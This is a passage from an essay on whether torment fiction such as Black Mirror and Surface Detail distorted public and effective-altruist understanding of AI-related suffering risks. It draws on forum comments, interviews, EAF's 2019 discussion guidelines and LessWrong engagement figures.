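A better example of a gap is a video from May 2024, *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction*, on the YouTube channel Rational Animations. Its main scriptwriters, Liu and Writer (the second name is a pseudonym), told viewers that sadists could cause suffering on this scale, and so could accidents, neglect and war. A commenter on the EA Forum was surprised that they had left out conflict between advanced AI systems, one of CLR's priorities. The script mentions war and coercion, so the omission is narrower than the comment suggests, but a viewer would not learn that AIs might threaten each other or that anyone studies how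 they could bargain. Fiction is unlikely to have caused the omission, because Liu and Writer took their scenarios from Baumann's general introduction, which contains no stories.

Banks's novel *Surface Detail* plainly influenced one reader of Dawn Drescher's *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* (2023), a forum post about the neglect of s-risks. The reader guessed that people who knew the novel would tend to take s-risks seriously and that others would not. The reader also pointed out that the novel's hells depend on religious fundamentalists who want to punish people. Outside that setting, the reader found it hard to imagine anyone wanting to inflict suffering on a huge scale, and thought kinder people might step in, as they do in the novel.

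The novel had made the subject vivid for this reader, but it had also led the reader to look for someone who would *want* the suffering and, finding few candidates, to consider the risk small. Drescher replied that there were plenty of realistic scenarios, modelled on what terrorists do when they fight powerful governments, in which the suffering is a means of pressure. The commenter on Daniel's talk who reasoned from the demon in *Unsong* had made a similar mistake, and in both cases the story made s-risks seem less likely.

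Another commenter under Drescher's post worried mainly about cruelty but cited no story. They thought AI was unlikely to produce much suffering, on purpose or by accident, but that human sadists would probably torture uploads for fun, running many at once and at high speed. They ranked s-risks as their second most important cause. A focus on malice can therefore come from an argument about what people would do with the technology, whether or not that argument is right.

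The organisation's priorities count against the claim that the stories steered research towards malice. *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, published at the end of 2019, describes s-risks from conflict as among the most important, tractable and neglected. It lists "hatred, sadism, and other kinds of malevolence" among topics that the foundation considered very important but that did not fit its research agenda. If anything, the agenda gave malice less attention than the foundation's view of its importance might have justified.

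Recent writing aimed at policymakers also differs from torment fiction. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, worry about misuse and misalignment, but also about AI that follows values in which preventing suffering has no priority. Such an AI could make today's moral blind spots permanent. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* adds harmful institutions and the concentration of power. Ellison's AM would fit awkwardly into either account because it torments its prisoners deliberately.

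### Victims who can speak

Most victims in torment fiction are people, or copies of people, who can say what is happening to them. Greta's copy argues with Matt, and the narrator of Ellison's story describes his own torment. Such stories might lead audiences to neglect animals, simple subroutines and anything else that suffers but cannot say so.

Some popular accounts narrow the subject to human beings. James Miller's *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* (2025) describes suffering risks as futures in which large numbers of humans endure intense and lasting pain. *The Policy* (2025), a blog post explaining a work of the same name, glosses the term s-risk as "We survive, but wish we hadn't," which is very nearly the plot of Ellison's story. In FRI's scenarios, most of the victims would be new minds, and there might be no humans left among them.

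Readers often focus on the same thing. The posts collected under LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* include a 2023 question about how likely an AI is to end up "torturing us" and a 2025 question about the risk to "contemporary humans".

But people hardly need fiction to care about their own fate. Drescher listed egoism among the possible reasons for the neglect of s-risks. The worst of them would probably not affect anyone now alive, or any biological creature, whereas extinction would. On this account, people already cared mainly about creatures like themselves, and the stories suited that concern.

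Baumann described a similar bias in *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, a Future of Life Institute interview he gave after publishing a book on s-risks in 2022. He thought people would be more likely to care about a program if it sounded human or ran inside a cute robot, though neither shows whether it can suffer. He also said that one individual's suffering can be more moving than the possible suffering of a trillion. Screenwriters know this too, which is presumably why *Black Mirror* focuses on one character, Greta, rather than on a vast number of suffering programs.

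A story with a human-like victim may even help a little. A viewer who feels sorry for Greta's copy has accepted, at least while watching, that software could matter morally. That sympathy may not extend to a program that cannot plead, but the viewer is still closer to the researchers' concern than someone who has never considered the question.

An example can also be vivid without a victim who talks. Liu and Writer asked viewers to imagine a sentient program that accidentally ends up suffering terribly. Someone copies it onto billions of computers, and it cannot tell anyone about its pain. Factory farming, where the victims cannot speak either, is the standard comparison in the introductions by Hilton, Baumann and DiGiovanni, and Miller uses it too.

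Audiences do not always accept the comparison. Under the video, one commenter proposed treating factory farming as an s-risk that had already happened. Another strongly disagreed and thought its badness "absolutely nothing" next to digital minds trapped in hell. This commenter did not mention a story either, but was comparing real animals with imaginary prisoners, and people can imagine a hell as bad as they like. Torment fiction supplies its audience with such hells, so it could plausibly make real suffering look mild by contrast, though nobody in the thread tested whether it does.

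### Science fiction and religion

Liu and Writer admitted that examples of s-risks "can sound like science fiction". They replied that some serious risks first appeared in novels, citing H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), in which bombs powered by artificial radioactive elements destroy hundreds of cities. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a danger must be unreal because a novelist described it, but it doesn't show that s-risks are real, since Wells also wrote about a Martian invasion and a time machine. Atomic bombs were worth taking seriously because of the physics of radioactivity, which Wells had read about. The case for s-risks likewise depends on whether software can suffer and what people would do with it.

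In the interview, Baumann was wary of examples for much the same reason. When asked for some, he called the question tricky because any particular scenario can sound far-fetched. He offered a future Hitler with a permanent world government. Then he recommended *Black Mirror* for "some inspiration", although his written introductions had avoided stories. He immediately added that an s-risk did not have to be "sci-fi-ish" and could arise if people spread into space and took animal farming with them.

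His hesitation is understandable, but leaving out the television series would not solve the problem. Space settlement and sentient software sound like science fiction because novelists have written about them for a century, and a speaker who never mentioned a story would still have to explain both.

Miller thought the resemblance to religion was an advantage. In Miller's view, warnings about extinction had failed to slow AI development because powerful people had grown used to them and saw dangerous technology as a contest they might win. Miller thought the threat of pain would be harder to ignore. Medieval nobles had paid for cathedrals and gone on crusades to escape damnation, and Dante's *Inferno* and Roko's basilisk had fascinated people in a way that death alone did not. Miller conceded that suffering risks were less likely than extinction but thought they might still influence leaders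 more.

However, the nobles already believed in hell, so their example shows that fear of damnation can move believers, but not that describing damnation can persuade sceptics. A commenter objected that s-risks are even more speculative than extinction, and that comparing them to hell makes it easy to dismiss them as "religious-style apocalypse thinking dressed in scientific language". The reply was that the audience had to include the Trump administration, and that a connection with religion might help there. The objection and the reply could each be right about a different audience.

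To show that the stories reduced support for the field, someone would need to find donors, researchers or institutions that stayed away because of them. The reasons people give for staying away are mostly different. Drescher's list includes the sadness of the subject, its association with negative utilitarianism (the view that reducing suffering is all that matters), the difficulty some people have finding a way to contribute with their skills, and the belief that s-risks are too unlikely. Hilton guessed that outcomes worse than extinction were much less likely than extinction itself, and said this was part of the reason 80,000 Hours gave them less attention. He estimated that fewer than 50 people in the world worked explicitly on reducing s-risks.

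Hilton's reasons for "too unlikely" were that there may be strong incentives to prevent such outcomes and that most agents seek happiness and avoid suffering. Neither reason concerns television, though the phrase could be a polite way of saying "too much like television". The foundation did not mention fiction either when it explained its isolation. It reported that people working on s-risks and people working on extinction had collaborated little until 2018, so its work had received less engagement than it could have. It said it had responded by doing less public moral advocacy.

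### Fear, and the guidelines of 2019

FRI's own staff warned that vivid scenes could do harm. Vollmer and Torges wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (2019) with Gloor and Althaus, who had written the 2016 essay. The document advises people who write or speak about s-risks. The four began it in March 2019 and last updated it that September.

Vollmer and colleagues worried mainly about violence. Someone might believe that the future will contain more bad than good, that people should act on their own calculations whatever others think, and that they should follow ideas literally to their conclusions. A person with all three beliefs might try to cause human extinction or obstruct efforts to prevent it. Vollmer and colleagues knew of no actual cases, but they thought such an attempt would be wrong and would probably backfire, increasing suffering and turning people against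 anyone concerned with it.

They therefore advised writers to concentrate on practical ways to reduce s-risks, present opposing views fairly and promote cooperation. They also asked writers to consider whether their least sophisticated reader could come away thinking the future is worse than the writer believes.

The last of Vollmer and colleagues' four main recommendations concerns vivid descriptions of suffering. They warned that graphic passages could lead to rash, emotional decisions and to a "distorted view of how likely specific bad outcomes are". They accepted that these passages can convey how bad an experience is, but wanted writers to use them only where integral to the point, and with context and caveats. They extended the advice to vivid descriptions of dystopian futures, which would cover most torment fiction, although they named no story.

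Daniel's talk predates the guidelines but would have partly met them. He told the audience that Greta's story would probably not come true, which is the kind of caveat the guidelines recommend. Whether the scene was integral is debatable, since he could have made nearly every point using factory farming as his example.

The guidelines are good evidence that FRI's staff considered this kind of distortion possible, but weaker evidence that it had happened, because Vollmer and colleagues cited no misled readers or experiments. Drescher thought the fear of inspiring violence was greatly exaggerated, and compared it to refusing to discuss gun violence in public in case it encourages people who want to overthrow the US constitution.

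Stories are not the only reason that s-risk material frightens some readers. In a comment on the foundation's plans for 2020, a reader quoted the sentence that names strategic threats by powerful AI agents as possibly among the largest sources of expected suffering, and replied, "Thanks, this is pretty horrifying." That sentence has no characters or setting and reads like a policy document.

The more serious part of the complaint is that a story frightens people without informing them. Miller's post only partly fits this description, because it offers some practical proposals, such as a rule against building systems that can cause sustained human suffering. But Miller wanted leaders to imagine their own children in constant pain, and gave no figure for how likely that was. In an aside, Miller also urges frightened readers not to end their lives, and bases this on a speculative idea about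 parallel universes. Explaining how improbable such scenarios are would have been more reassuring.

Baumann and Drescher gave calmer advice that a reader who knew the subject only from *Black Mirror* would not guess. Baumann said that people who find the subject too depressing can leave the worst scenarios to others and reduce the risk indirectly, for example by working on better politics. Drescher pointed out that s-risk research mostly means writing papers and game theory simulations, which makes it easy to block out thoughts of suffering.

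### Whether a vivid case won attention

Even if a story misleads some people, it may reach others whom an abstract essay would not. A sixteen-year-old who commented on Drescher's post had tried essays by CLR, Tomasik, Baumann and others but found them "too hard and theoretical". The commenter wrote that it was difficult to imagine an AI suffering and that a list of concrete scenarios would help, including some in which AI never becomes sentient but humans and animals suffer. Drescher mentioned a few routes and added that the most convincing arguments usually come up in private conversation, which doesn't help most readers.

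This commenter had asked for scenarios, which a writer can supply without a plot. The request is therefore a better argument for concrete examples in general than for torment fiction.

LessWrong's page gives a rough idea of how much attention different approaches attracted on that site.

| Post on LessWrong | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the 2016 essay by Althaus and Gloor | October 2016 | 13 | 4 |
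| Link to Daniel's talk | June 2017 | 31 | 106 |
| Preface to Clifton's agenda on conflict | December 2019 | 62 | 10 |
| Drescher on "AI hell" | May 2023 | 95 | 101 |
| *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* | September 2023 | 118 | 7 |
| Rational Animations video | May 2024 | 54 | 2 |
| Miller on hell and suffering risks | October 2025 | −2 | 9 |

The talk that opened with Greta attracted more than 25 times as many comments as the essay. But a technical post about spite scored highest, and the two posts with "hell" in the title did very differently from each other. Drescher's title was also a question, which invites answers. Points from different years are hard to compare because the number of active users changed. The figures suggest at most that a striking presentation can start an argument, and do not show that it wins approval.

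Whether a story is worth the confusion it causes depends on how many people it reaches and what the confused ones do. Suppose 1,000 people open an introduction. With a story at the top, 300 finish it and 60 of those are misled. Without the story, 50 finish and 3 are misled. The story adds 193 well-informed readers and 57 misled ones, so it is worth using unless a misled reader does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as an informed reader does good.

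These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Most misled readers will do no harm beyond repeating a mistake to others. Vollmer and colleagues were concerned about the very rare reader who acts violently on a mistake, and one such person could outweigh any number of well-informed readers.

### What would show an effect on research

None of these threads shows that fiction changed what anyone at FRI studied. Evidence of such an influence would resemble the foundation's own statement that feedback from other effective altruists had led it to spend less time on public moral advocacy and more on research.

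The foundation also expected the guidelines to increase interest among major funders, and when discussing this it mentioned a two-year grant of 1 million dollars from the Open Philanthropy Project. Spread evenly, the grant would cover about half of the foundation's planned 2020 budget of 994,000 dollars. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote corresponding guidelines that asked people focused on extinction to give s-risks more attention.

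A commenter on the plans suspected a one-sided deal, in which people with suffering-focused views weakened their case in return for grants. The foundation's representative disagreed, saying that both sets of guidelines recommended much the same balance and that nuanced arguments would persuade more people. Whoever was right, their dispute involved dates, sums of money and a stated reason, and the plans contain nothing comparable about a story.

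However, the public silence about fiction is weaker evidence than it looks, at least from 2019 onwards. By then the guidelines discouraged vivid descriptions and suggested circulating sensitive material privately among researchers. The foundation shared nine internal articles and working papers with workshop participants that year. A researcher who had taken an idea from *Black Mirror* would have had good reason to leave it out of the published version. The guidelines explain less of the silence before 2019, although Vollmer and colleagues wrote that their community had always been careful about how it wrote.

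Internal documents could therefore settle more than published ones. The most useful would be early drafts or workshop notes in which someone proposes a topic because of a story, or drops one because it sounds too much like a story. Funding decisions could also help. The foundation's fund made six grants worth $221,306 in its first open round, in 2019. The reasons for accepting and rejecting applications might show whether projects on cruelty were unusually easy or difficult to fund.

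When the interviewer asked Baumann what had drawn him to s-risks, he cited effective altruism and his interest in working out which problems matter most. Later he said there might be a bias in favour of the subject, because it could be "sexy to think about those sci-fi scenarios" and more exciting than practical work. He thought the opposite bias, the wish to look away from suffering, was probably stronger. Even if science fiction did attract people to the field, they could still have spent their time on bargaining theory, as many at CLR did.

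Researchers could check the guess about *Surface Detail* fairly easily by surveying whether people who work on s-risks are more likely than other effective altruists to have read the novel. Banks may attract readers who already think about minds in computers, so researchers would also have to ask whether respondents read the novel before they started worrying about s-risks.
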